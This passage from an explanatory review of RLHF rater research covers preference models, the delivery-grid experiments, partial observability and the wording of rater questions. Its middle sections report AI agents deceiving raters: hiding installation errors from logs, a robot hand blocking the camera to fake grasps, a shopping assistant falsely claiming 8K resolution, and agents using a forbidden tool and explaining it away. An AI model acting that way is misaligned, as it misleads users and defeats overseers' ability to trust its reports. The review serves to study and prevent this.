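The study also simulated the problem in small grid worlds with a safe exit worth 50 and one or more risky exits. Agents trained on 3,000 synthetic comparisons based on regret behaved almost optimally in every world. Agents trained on labels based on partial return failed in all ten worlds where a risky exit could win 1,000 or lose 50, although the gamble was well worth taking. A program produced the labels, so the simulations show what agents can learn from each kind of judgement, but they did not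 test how people treat luck. The researchers suspected that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the rating interface.

### Rewards that equal-length clips cannot reveal

Under partial return, labels also cannot determine which constant to add to the reward for every step, even in games without luck. Adding a constant c to each step's reward raises both totals in a pair of three-step clips by 3c, so the difference between them stays the same, and so does the predicted choice.

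Adding the same amount to every step's reward does no harm in a game of fixed length, because every way of playing gains the same total. But the van's game ends when the van reaches the goal. With the true rewards, finishing in 5 moves earns 45 and finishing in 100 earns −50. If the reward model adds 2 to every step, each ordinary move earns 1 instead of losing 1, and the totals become 55 and 150. The agent now does best by never reaching the goal, even though the reward model fits the labels exactly as well as before.

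Under the regret model, reaching the goal with the altered rewards would count as a mistake, so the model would predict that raters reject clips in which the van arrives. Real raters would not reject them, and training on their ratings would correct the constant.

A partial remedy is to include clips in which the game ends early and fill their remaining steps with zero reward. A clip that reaches the goal on its first move then has one real step, while the clip it is compared with may have three, so the constant no longer cancels. The remedy assumes that raters place no value on the time after the end, but they may, since a van that has finished could be free to start another delivery. Instructions for a task that can end early should therefore explain how to compare a finished attempt with one that is still going.

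Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the endings from their tasks. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that the same problem may partly explain why so many researchers make every task the same length.

### The delivery game

To find out how people judge clips, the same study recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They rated a delivery van's behavior on a ten-by-ten grid. The rewards resembled those in the example above, with added penalties for brick roads and roadblocks and a penalty of 50 for hitting a sheep, which also ended the game. Participants first drove the van themselves and learned the rewards as amounts of money. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

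The researchers collected data from 143 people and kept 50, who had made 1,812 comparisons. They excluded 58 people for poor scores on a test of the rules and 35 more for preferring a clip where the van hit a sheep over one where it didn't. Hitting a sheep is terrible under both partial return and regret, so this filter doesn't obviously favour either. But the results come from attentive people who knew exactly what everything was worth, which few raters of real agents know. The researchers also chose many pairs that rank differently under the two measures, so the pairs aren't typical of what raters see.

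They then used the true rewards to predict the participants' choices. The loss is the cross-entropy used in reward-model training, averaged over comparisons they had held out from the fitting. The last column converts this loss into the typical probability that each model assigned to the participant's actual answer.

| Preference model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
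| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Start, reward and end weighted separately | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither predicted them well. Some loss is unavoidable, because each answer of "same" adds at least 0.69 to the loss whatever the model predicts. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, made no difference to any of the models.

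The last row of the table comes closest to showing what raters take into account. For this row, the researchers estimated the weight of each component from the data. Relative to a weight of 1 for the reward inside the clip, the value of the final position had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting position −0.53. Under partial return, these two weights would be 0 and 0, and under regret they would be 1 and −1. Participants therefore counted where the van ended up almost as much as what it earned on the way, but corrected for only about half of the advantage of its starting position. If people judge other agents similarly, an agent that starts in a good position will get better ratings than its behaviour deserves, unless the instructions prevent it.

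Because the game had no element of chance, these data cannot show whether people follow regret or change in expected return.

The researchers also trained agents on the human labels and scored them on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible. With the 1,437 labels from the first round, the agent whose training assumed regret scored 0.999, while the one whose training assumed partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random. The first round had no pairs with clips that ended early, so those labels could not determine the constant. When the researchers added such pairs, both agents drove almost perfectly.

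Regret still had an advantage when labels were scarce. It produced significantly better agents with batches of about 90 or 36 labels, but with about 18 the difference could have been due to chance. The severe failure of partial return therefore came from the missing endings, and the remaining difference was mostly in how many labels each method needed.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Reward models that assume people judge by partial return have worked surprisingly well if people do not in fact judge that way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If raters judge by regret while training assumes partial return, training looks for a number at each step whose sum over a clip explains the raters' choices. That number is the negative of each action's regret, which researchers call the advantage.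 The reward model therefore learns the advantage, and the agent receives it as if it were a reward.

In the van's game, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, although the true reward for either is −1. An agent that maximises advantage still drives to the goal. It also gets immediate feedback on every step, instead of discovering through many trips that the goal is worth 50. Knox and colleagues proved that the best behaviour stays the same if the learned advantage is exact. In their simulations, agents needed less practice with a learned approximation of the advantage than with the true reward.

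The approximation can still go wrong, again because of the constant. A reward model that gives 1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away fits the labels equally well, but the van can then earn 1 per lap for ever by shuttling back and forth. If the constant is too low instead, it reduces the reward for every extra step, and the agent may hurry to end a task that it ought to continue.

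Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs. They compared agents that treated the learned advantage as a reward with agents that chose the action with the highest advantage, a choice the constant doesn't affect. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the most rewarding loop's total and whether the goal was to finish the task correctly predicted which agent did better. Adding clips that included steps after the end of the game moved the best actions' scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

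The "reward pits" that Ibarz and colleagues found in Atari look similar. Training on judgements of progress as if they were reward could produce such loops, though Ibarz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The argument also applies to language models. Raters usually compare single answers, and developers then train the model to maximise each answer's score on its own, even when the answer is one turn in a long conversation. Ignoring the later turns needs some justification if the score is a reward, but not if it is an advantage. An advantage already takes account of what can follow, so the answer with the highest score is the best choice.

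In the 2023 study, a program that judged by regret supplied all the labels. The study therefore explains how partial return could succeed if people judge by regret, but it adds no evidence that they do.

### For and against partial return

Partial return is much simpler to train with because it only requires adding up the predicted rewards in the clip. Regret depends on the best possible play, which depends on the rewards still being learned, so each adjustment to the reward model changes the value of every position. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* estimated these values from good behaviour worked out in advance for 70 other sets of rewards. That was manageable in a grid game with six reward features, but training was slower and the loss fluctuated. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* points to a later method, contrastive preference learning,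 which also assumes regret but learns the agent's behaviour directly from the labels, without recomputing the values.

Regret is also harder for raters to judge. Anyone who knows the rules can count good and bad events, but judging a decision requires some idea of what the best decision would have been. A rater who doesn't recognise a clever sacrifice in chess will treat it as a blunder. The delivery game's designers deliberately made bad driving obvious but the best route hard to find, and regret still predicted people's choices better.

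In simulations where a program labelled clips by one measure and training assumed the other, agents did better when training wrongly assumed partial return than when it wrongly assumed regret. The difference between the measures shrank with longer clips, and agents trained under the two assumptions performed about equally well when each clip lasted 20 moves instead of three.

The main objection to partial return is that people seldom judge by it. Knox and colleagues call it "rarely accurate" for clips, because a rater would have to ignore where the agent started, where it ended up and how lucky it was. The delivery game's results support them on the start and the end. However, it is a single game, and the study mentions no rule telling participants to ignore either, so it shows what people do when they choose the standard themselves. Raters firmly instructed to count only the events they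 see might come closer to partial return.

Regret and change in expected return have their own questionable assumption, that the agent will play perfectly once the clip ends. But raters who have watched a robot drop a cup ten times may see little value in a clip that ends with the cup in its gripper. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* mentions a related measure, the "bootstrapped return" of Marklund and Van Roy (2024), which does not assume that the agent plays perfectly or that the rater knows how the environment works.

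### Preferences that depend on earlier events

In all of these measures, the score for a moment depends only on the agent's situation and what it does next. But raters watch a clip from beginning to end, and what they saw in the first second can change how they judge the last one. *Preference Transformer* allows for this by giving each clip the total

$$\sum_{t} w_t \, r_t$$

Here the reward r at step t depends on everything in the clip up to that step. The weight w represents how much that step counts in the rater's choice, and it depends on the whole clip. If every weight is 1 and no reward depends on earlier steps, the formula reduces to partial return. The model estimates r and w with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

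Counting is a simple case in which memory matters. A robot in its first somersault can look just like one in its second, so a reward based only on the current moment cannot specify exactly two somersaults. The researchers used 300 human labels to teach Hopper to do a double backflip. An agent with an ordinary reward model failed to learn it.

They also compared three reward models trained on the same human labels. The table gives success rates for the robot arm and average scores for the other tasks. The last column shows results for agents trained on the tasks' true reward.

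| Task | Ordinary reward model | Memory, equal weights | Memory and learned weights | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and Walker | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gain was largest in the mazes and very small for the robot arm. Memory alone cannot explain the gain in the mazes, because the model with memory and equal weights did little better there than the ordinary one. The learned weights may be the reason, but the two models with memory also used different kinds of network, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the network. In a maze, the weights peaked at a few critical moments, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. This fits the idea that a rater's choice depends on a handful of events.

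The maze results can also be explained without memory. The researchers, who served as raters, often disagreed with a synthetic rater that added up the reward in each clip. In their example, the human raters noticed which way the robot was heading, which the sum did not reflect. Regret and change in expected return would also give a robot credit for heading the right way, using only its current position and direction. *Preference Transformer* did not test its own measure against either of these, though it suggested combining its approach with regret. The results are therefore better evidence against partial return than for any particular replacement.

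## Theory: what the rater cannot see

The preference models in the previous section assume that the rater knows what happened in a clip. But a robot's arm can hide the object in its gripper, and a program can change files without showing anything on the screen. The rater then has to guess what they couldn't see, and the agent trains on feedback based on that guess.

### Rating what one believes happened

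Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this does to training. In their setting the agent has full information about its situation, while the rater receives only observations, such as a video or a log file. From the observations o, the rater forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each course of events h that could have produced them. The rater then averages the true return G over these possibilities:

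$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{h} B(h \mid o)\, G(h)$$

This average is called the observed return. Suppose a successful grasp is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and the robot's arm blocks the rater's view. A rater who thinks success and failure equally likely gives the clip an observed return of 0.5, whatever the robot did. When comparing two clips, the rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with observed returns in place of the actual totals.

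Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. The main proposition is that, with unlimited comparisons, an agent is optimal under RLHF if it has the highest possible average observed return, so training maximises the return that the rater imagines.

The proposition assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that raters' choices follow the formula, and that their beliefs depend only on what they observe. Real people are less predictable, and Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as those in their model. The assumption about beliefs matters most for rating instructions. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would give feedback that is correct on average even without watching, because they would know how often a blocked view hides a failure. Raters rarely know this frequency, which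 changes as the agent learns.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can overestimate or underestimate an attempt. An agent's observed return equals its true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, with both averages taken over all of its attempts.

Suppose training produces the agent that looks best to raters, but another agent, which looks worse, is actually best. Raters must then overestimate the trained agent more on average than the best agent, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this and name the two failures. In deceptive inflation, the trained agent has a higher observed return than the best agent, and raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, the trained agent has a lower true return than the best agent, and raters underestimate it less. Neither definition depends on the agent's intentions.

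The paper illustrates deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software while the rater reads only a log. A successful installation is worth 10 points and a visible failure is worth −5. The agent can also keep errors out of the log, and a failure hidden this way is worth, say, −6. If the log doesn't mention the software, the agent may have hidden a failure or may never have tried to install it, which is worth 0. A rater who thinks these equally likely values such a log at −3. Because that is better than −5, the agent learns to hide its errors unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

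Their everyday example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could report last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning. If the student reports for the whole hour instead, the adviser learns more about the work, but the time is badly spent.

In the software version of this example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long log, which the rater would rather not read. A sceptical rater takes silence to mean that the agent didn't try, so the agent learns to produce the long log, while a trusting rater gives credit for silence, so the agent learns to skip the installation. No level of trust in between leads to the quiet installation that the rater wants, because skipping leaves the same silence as a quiet success and never risks a visible error. Telling raters how to interpret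 silence cannot solve this problem, but a one-line message confirming success would.

### Three rules for a blocked view

A hypothetical robot task shows how much the rule for missing evidence matters. Policy H grasps the object in 60% of clips and visibly fails in the rest. Policy C grasps it in full view in 30% of clips, but blocks the camera and fails in the other 70%. Policy S also grasps it in full view in 30% of clips and blocks the camera in the other 70%, but it succeeds there too.

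| | Policy H | Policy C | Policy S |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Score if raters credit half of the blocked clips | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Score if blocked clips count as failures | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Score if raters answer "can't tell" and those clips are left out | 60% | 100% | 100% |

If raters count half of the blocked clips as successes, Policy C scores higher than Policy H, even though C's true success rate is half of H's. This is deceptive inflation, because C gains 35 points from clips in which it failed. C scores higher whenever raters count more than three-sevenths (about 43%) of its blocked clips as successes.

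Leaving out the blocked clips is even worse, although "can't tell" is the honest answer for them. Policy C then gets a perfect score from the 30% of clips in which it didn't block the view. This applies most directly to evaluations, which report a success rate over the clips that raters could judge. When a reward model is trained on comparisons, dropping pairs with blocked clips leaves it without labels for blocked views, so its scores for them depend on how it generalises from other clips. Rubrics that require raters to answer "unknown" raise the same problem, since somebody still has to decide how to count those answers.

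Counting blocked clips as failures removes the reward for hiding failures. Christiano and colleagues did something similar in their Pendulum rule, which favoured a visible pendulum that had not fallen over one out of view. But counting blocked clips as failures also ranks Policy H above Policy S, which never fails. An agent trained this way would learn to keep its grasps in view even if that made it drop the object more often, which is overjustification. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the task, but it probably is if a hidden failure could injure someone.

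Under any instruction that refers only to the video, Policy C and Policy S get the same score, because the rater sees the same mixture of visible grasps and blocked views for both. Telling them apart requires another source of information, such as a second camera or a sensor in the gripper.

Raters don't need the extra view for every clip. If they check ten blocked clips from each policy with a second camera, they will find no successes for C and ten for S. They can then apply those success rates to the remaining blocked clips, which brings the scores to their true values of 30% for C and 100% for S. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest combining a few expensive ratings based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial views. The checks would have to continue throughout training, because an agent that once hid only successes may start to hide failures.

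### The robot hand that seemed to grasp

Rules for missing evidence also depend on raters noticing that something is missing. In its 2017 announcement, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters watching the flat video had no reason to answer "can't tell", because they thought they had seen a grasp.

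OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth, but did not change the question raters were asked. The announcement does not report how often the robot fooled raters before or after the change, so the case shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

A more specific instruction, such as to count a grasp only if the object left the table, might also have helped, because a lift is easier to judge without depth than whether the fingers surround the object. That would work only if the clip was long enough to show the lift and the camera angle made it visible. The instruction would also change the task slightly, since a robot that grips an object firmly without raising it would get no credit.

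### When training can correct for the rater's belief

If developers know what raters believed, they can interpret the labels differently. Suppose a rater approves of the robot-hand clip, and the developers know the rater thought the robot had grasped the object. They can then treat the label as approval of grasping, and reward actual grasps in training instead of hands in front of objects. The training software must be able to tell the two apart, for example by reading the object's position from the simulator.

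Lang and colleagues showed that when raters see everything, their comparisons determine the return of every complete attempt up to a constant, which doesn't affect which agent is best. When raters see only part of what happened, their comparisons may leave more than a constant undetermined, even if the developers know the raters' beliefs exactly. Suppose two outcomes always look the same, and the rater always thinks them equally likely. Adding 10 points to the value of one and subtracting 10 from the other leaves their average unchanged, so the rater makes the same choices and developers can't tell from the labels which set of values the rater holds.

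The set of changes that raters' choices cannot reveal is called the ambiguity. In symbols, it is

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

The set ker **B** contains the changes in return that average to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation. The set im **Γ** contains the changes that can be produced by assigning a reward to each state and adding up the rewards over an attempt. The labels determine the true return, up to the harmless constant, exactly when zero is the only change in both sets.

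The ambiguity remains in the example of hidden errors because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so the labels determine only an average value for the two. In the example of quiet installation, quiet successes and skipped installations still look the same, but the ambiguity disappears because changes to their rewards that cancel out would also change the returns of other attempts, which the rater can tell apart.

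Lang and colleagues tested this correction on four versions of the two examples, using a synthetic rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three versions. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the ambiguity remained. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. No people gave ratings in this work, so it tests the mathematics only.

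Written instructions could make the correction easier. Without a rule for blocked views, developers have to estimate what each rater believed had happened. If the instructions tell everyone to count a blocked clip as a failure, developers know what the label means for those clips and need not treat it as evidence that no grasp happened out of view. This assumes that raters recognise blocked views and follow the rule.

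Raters also cannot realistically assign probabilities to every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the robot grasped the object or knocked something over. A rater has an impression of how strongly each feature is present and adds up the features' values. The ambiguity disappears if raters' impressions across all observations cover the combinations of features that can occur. If every clip that looks like a grasp also looks like a lift, for example, developers cannot tell from the labels how much raters value a grasp without a lift. They could try to fill this gap by showing clips that clearly contain one without the other.

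Lang and Forré don't require developers to know the rater's exact list of features. Developers can use another list if it can represent every set of values that the rater's list can, and if the labels leave no ambiguity under it. They propose that later experiments try building such a list from the internal representations of large pretrained models.

### Feedback after the outcome

Some missing information becomes available later. A customer who cannot check an assistant's claims about a product before buying it can find out afterwards whether it works. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared immediate feedback with feedback given in hindsight, after the rater learns what followed. The assistants in the study were language models that gave advice instead of acting in a game or on a computer, but their raters faced the same problem of missing evidence.

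In the main task, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant could see a table of three products' features, while the customer had to ask about them. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

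A larger language model played the customer during training, simulated the outcome and served as the model rater. For each task, it produced 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and the true score rose together.

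Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people recruited online. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people dealt with the assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten with the one trained on feedback given in hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it, and everyone gave a second rating.

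| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Return rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before learning how their purchases turned out. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, these first ratings were not significantly related to how well the purchases turned out. Its average rating fell by more than a point when the same people learned what they had bought. That drop is good evidence that information affects ratings, because the raters and the interaction had not changed. The evidence about training is less direct, because a model supplied the training feedback and the assistants were small, with about eight billion parameters each.

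Showing raters the outcome can also lead them to reward luck, as in the lottery example. This hardly matters in the shopping task, where a television either has 8K resolution or does not. It would matter more for an assistant that recommends investments, where one good month is weak evidence of good advice. Developers could reduce the influence of luck by simulating many outcomes for the same decision.

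Simulated outcomes can remove the incentive to mislead without being perfectly accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator only has to be independent of what the assistant told the customer. If the assistant falsely praises a product, the simulated purchase still turns out badly, so the assistant gets no reward for the claim. But a simulator that consistently overrates a type of product will still teach the assistant to recommend it.

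### Ratings based on the full record

For agents that search the web or operate software, the evidence the rater cannot see is often in a log of their actions. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based only on final results with penalties from a model rater that read the complete record. They trained three small language models, with four to eight billion parameters, to search for answers, shop online and role-play a professional who has to explain a past mistake.

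In the search task, the agent had a tool that returned the correct answer, but its instructions prohibited using it. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The table shows how often each agent used the forbidden tool. The two versions with a full record began from agents already trained on results alone.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
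| Before training on the task | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Reward for a correct answer only | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Full record, model rater fixed | 48.0% | 97.3% | 24.8% |
| Full record, model rater trained alongside the agent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training on results alone also cut to zero the share of questions that agents answered correctly without the tool. With the full record and a model rater that kept learning, the share rose to between 38% and 47%, compared with 16% to 33% before any training on the task. In the shopping task, the same approach raised the share of purchases that fully succeeded without forbidden tools from almost nothing to between 67% and 86%.

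In the search task, raters could have found some of the missing evidence in the sources that agents had to state. Agents trained on results alone used the forbidden tool without disclosing it in only 5% to 15% of cases, so a rater instructed to check the stated sources could have caught most of the violations without a full record. The record was necessary when the agent presented its answer as the result of an ordinary search.

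The model rater's instructions, which resemble the 2017 rule about witnessed events, tell it to use only the material supplied and not to guess. It must quote both the behaviour it objects to and the evidence against it, and a separate program checks that the quotations appear in the record. In a test without this program, the model that reviewed the accusations approved about half of the unfounded ones, and the agent stopped completing tasks without the forbidden tool. Judging only what is visible is much safer when the record includes the agent's actions as well as its final answer.

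Full information alone did not prevent deception. In the role-play task, the ordinary reward model received the whole transcript, including a private log of what the agent had done. After training on its scores, the three agents gave deceptive explanations in 93%, 77% and 31% of cases, as judged by another model rater. That rater agreed with human judgements in 93% of 480 checks. Li and colleagues describe deception as rising to nearly 100% in every task, but in their results for this one, it fell from 69% to 31% for the largest model.

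The fixed and trained model raters in the table had the same instructions and saw the same records, so the difference in results came from training. In the role-play task, deception remained at 60%, 22% and 97% with the fixed rater but fell to between 6% and 9% with the trained one. Agents had found explanations that the fixed rater did not recognise as misleading, even though it had the evidence. The study did not test whether human raters with the same instructions and records would have done better.

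## Experiments that change the question put to raters

Fuller records and feedback after the outcome change what raters know. An easier option is to change only the question and keep the clips and information the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this with the delivery game from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers. The paper's first version, from 2025, compared three questions in a game without chance events. The 2026 version added a game with chance events and tested whether training raters in one game affects how they judge another.

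### Three questions about the same clips

As in the earlier study, participants first drove the van themselves and learned what each event was worth. Coins stayed in place after the van collected them, so a coin could at best cancel the penalty for a move.

Each participant then compared 50 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair started from the same square, and most clips showed three moves that a program had picked at random. Of the 500 pairs the researchers prepared, 72 included a clip that ended early because the van reached the destination or hit a sheep. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one question to answer about every pair.

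| Question | What the researchers wanted raters to judge |
|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | Nothing in particular (the comparison group) |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret |

In the earlier example of two clips, the van that turned away to collect a coin had better immediate outcomes than the van that drove straight towards the goal, but it made worse decisions.

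The researchers chose the wording by ranking several candidates themselves. For partial return, they rejected a question that told raters to consider "only exactly what happened during the path". That question was the closest to the rule of Christiano and colleagues, who told people rating clips of robots to judge by the events they saw in the clip. The experiment therefore did not test that rule. "Immediate outcomes" may also be vaguer than the rejected wording, since a rater could count a good position at the end of the clip as an outcome.

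### A small shift towards outcomes

The researchers recruited 60 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and excluded 33 for poor understanding or inattention. That left nine people and up to 450 labels per question. After the researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers, 434 labels remained for the neutral question, 437 for immediate outcomes and 442 for decision-making.

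They then used the true rewards to check how well partial return and regret explained each group's answers. They measured the cross-entropy loss, allowing for how randomly people answered, and how often the answers matched those of an error-free rater, who always picks the clip with the higher partial return or the lower regret.

The share of answers that matched partial return rose from 54.8% with the neutral question to 65.2% with the question about immediate outcomes, or about five more matching answers per participant. The loss also fell. Both changes were statistically significant (p < 0.05), meaning a difference this large would arise less than one time in 20 if the wording had no effect.

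The question about decision-making had no clear effect. Answers to it matched regret 68.7% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the neutral question. The loss moved slightly in the intended direction, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.685). In their summary table, the researchers mark both checks as moving in the intended direction, although the share of matching answers fell.

The result may be uneven partly because people already judged decisions without being asked to. Their answers to the neutral question matched regret far more often than they matched partial return, which left less room for improvement. The practice sessions may also have contributed. While participants drove the van, the screen showed their "score so far", which is the partial return. The question about immediate outcomes was therefore about a number they already knew, while nothing on the screen showed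 how good their decisions were.

Asking about immediate outcomes made raters pay more attention to the reward inside the clip, but they still gave credit for ending in a good position. When the researchers plotted the answers, the value of the van's final position appeared to affect people's choices under all three questions. Raters asked about immediate outcomes also matched partial return less often than raters asked the neutral question matched regret.

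The study compared each of the two pointed questions with the neutral one but did not report a significance test between the two pointed questions. That test would best show whether to ask raters to judge outcomes or decisions. The difference may be small, because partial return also explained the answers about decision-making slightly better than the answers to the neutral question.

### What agents learned from the answers

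To see whether the wording affected training, the researchers divided each group's labels into equal-sized training sets and learned a reward function from each set. They repeated this with ten random divisions and several set sizes. A program then worked out the best behaviour under each learned reward function, and the researchers scored that behaviour with the true rewards. They used the earlier study's scale, where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

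When training assumed partial return, labels from the question about immediate outcomes led to near-optimal driving more often than labels from the neutral question. Labels from the question about decision-making also outperformed the neutral labels in this way when training assumed regret. This is direct evidence that changing the question can change an agent's behaviour, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers judged the difference from graphs without a significance test, and the ten divisions were regroupings of answers from the same nine people.

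The result for decision-making is also hard to explain, because those answers were not measurably closer to regret. It may be chance, or a few pairs may matter much more than the rest. For example, a comparison between reaching the destination and stopping just short of it gives the reward model more information than a comparison between two aimless drives. If the question improved answers to the informative pairs, the average over all pairs might not show it.

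### How far to trust nine raters per question

The researchers based the number of pairs on an earlier experiment, in which they had displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. They had looked for the smallest number of labels that would reliably reveal the effect of that display. Rewording a question is a much weaker intervention, so the same number of labels could easily miss its effect. They had also planned for ten people per question, but for the question about decision-making, they could not find a tenth who passed the comprehension test before the pool of available participants might have changed.

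Their significance tests also treat every label as independent, although each person supplied about 48. If one participant cares a lot about coins, that preference affects all 48 answers. Suppose stable differences between people account for 5% of the variation in whether an answer matches partial return. In a simple comparison of the two groups, 437 labels would then carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. The standard error of the ten-point gap would rise from about three points to about six, and the gap would no longer be significant. The true figure could be lower or higher than 5%.

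The groups rated the same pairs, so a stricter analysis is possible. Each set of 50 pairs appears to have gone to one person per question, which gives nine matched sets. An analyst could count the sets in which the person asked about immediate outcomes matched partial return more often than the person asked the neutral question. That would have to happen in at least eight of the nine sets for a two-sided sign test to give p below 0.05. The researchers released their data, so others can run this test.

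The exclusions are another reason for caution. The researchers removed 11 of the 20 people who saw the neutral question, 9 of the 18 who saw the one about immediate outcomes and 13 of the 22 who saw the one about decision-making. They decided whom to remove mainly by using a quiz about the rules, which participants took after rating the clips, and they set its pass mark by looking at the spread of scores. They also removed anyone who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. Both filters are reasonable, since a rater who misunderstands the game cannot follow any standard. But the results describe only attentive people who understood the game, and the filtering could have made the groups no longer equivalent.

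The researchers see a practical advantage in being able to write a better question without knowing the true reward. However, their participants had learned the true reward before they saw the question, whereas people rating a household robot would not know it. A change of wording might affect these raters more, because more is open to interpretation, or less, because they cannot work out what "better decision-making" would mean for a robot.

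In this game, both clips in each pair started from the same square, so raters never had to decide whether to discount a head start. They could also see the whole map, so they never had to guess what had happened out of view. The experiment tested whether wording can shift raters between judging outcomes and judging decisions under these conditions.

### Wording in a game of chance

In the game without luck, regret and change in expected return are equivalent. The 2026 version of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* separated them by adding tunnels to the map. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random, at no cost. This is a good gamble when the van is far from its destination, because it may land near it, but a bad one when the van is already close, because it will probably end up further away.

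As with the lottery ticket, a rater who judges by regret ignores luck, in this case where the tunnel happened to lead, while one who judges by change in expected return counts it. The researchers asked ten people the neutral question and ten the question about decision-making. They asked another ten "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping the wording would draw attention to both the reward so far and the van's final position, and so to change in expected return.

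Neither question significantly moved raters towards its target. The share of answers that matched change in expected return was 69.4% with the "start with" question and 67.8% with the neutral one. The share that matched regret was 61.2% with the question about decision-making and 65.9% with the neutral one, yet the loss for raters asked about decision-making improved slightly. This can happen because the loss depends on how much the clips differ, so a group that makes fewer serious mistakes but more trivial ones can have a better loss and a lower share of matching answers.

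The "start with" question had a significant effect, but not on the intended measure. Regret explained answers to it significantly better than answers to the neutral question (p < 0.01), and somewhat better than answers to the question about decision-making. The "start with" question therefore came closest to eliciting judgements of decisions, although it did not mention decisions.

This may be partly because the two measures still overlap. They agree exactly on any pair in which neither van enters a tunnel, so an answer that fits one measure better will often fit the other better too. "To start with" may also have led people to imagine taking over the wheel and consider whether they would have entered the tunnel. The study did not test either idea. The researchers had not planned for this effect, and it is one of several comparisons among 30 people, so it could also be due to chance. Still,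 someone who writes a question to elicit one kind of judgement should check which kind it elicits.

Results for the learned rewards were also mixed. When training assumed that raters judge by change in expected return, labels from the "start with" question produced near-optimal driving more often than neutral labels. When training assumed that raters judge by regret, labels from the question about decision-making did better than neutral labels with larger training sets, but equally well or worse with smaller ones. This experiment provides little evidence that asking raters about the quality of decisions stops them from rewarding luck.

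### Showing raters the numbers

Two stronger interventions give an idea of how far ratings can move. In the first, all participants answered "Which shows better behavior?" One group of 39 people also saw each clip's score beside it, and another group of 43 saw its regret, labeled "opportunity cost". A comparison group of 42 saw only the clips. Nobody told participants to use the figures.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained people to apply a measure. Those trained on regret practised working out the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. When two clips start from the same square, the one with the higher possible final score always has the lower regret. Participants rated practice pairs, received corrections and read warnings such as "do not select the path that merely has the higher score so far". They then rated 50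 pairs by answering a question that named the measure. Because the question changed along with the training, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended measure. The new game in the last two rows is a space game, which the researchers used to test whether training carries over.

| What changed | Intended measure | Comparison group | Influenced group |
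|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown beside clips | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figures shown beside clips | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
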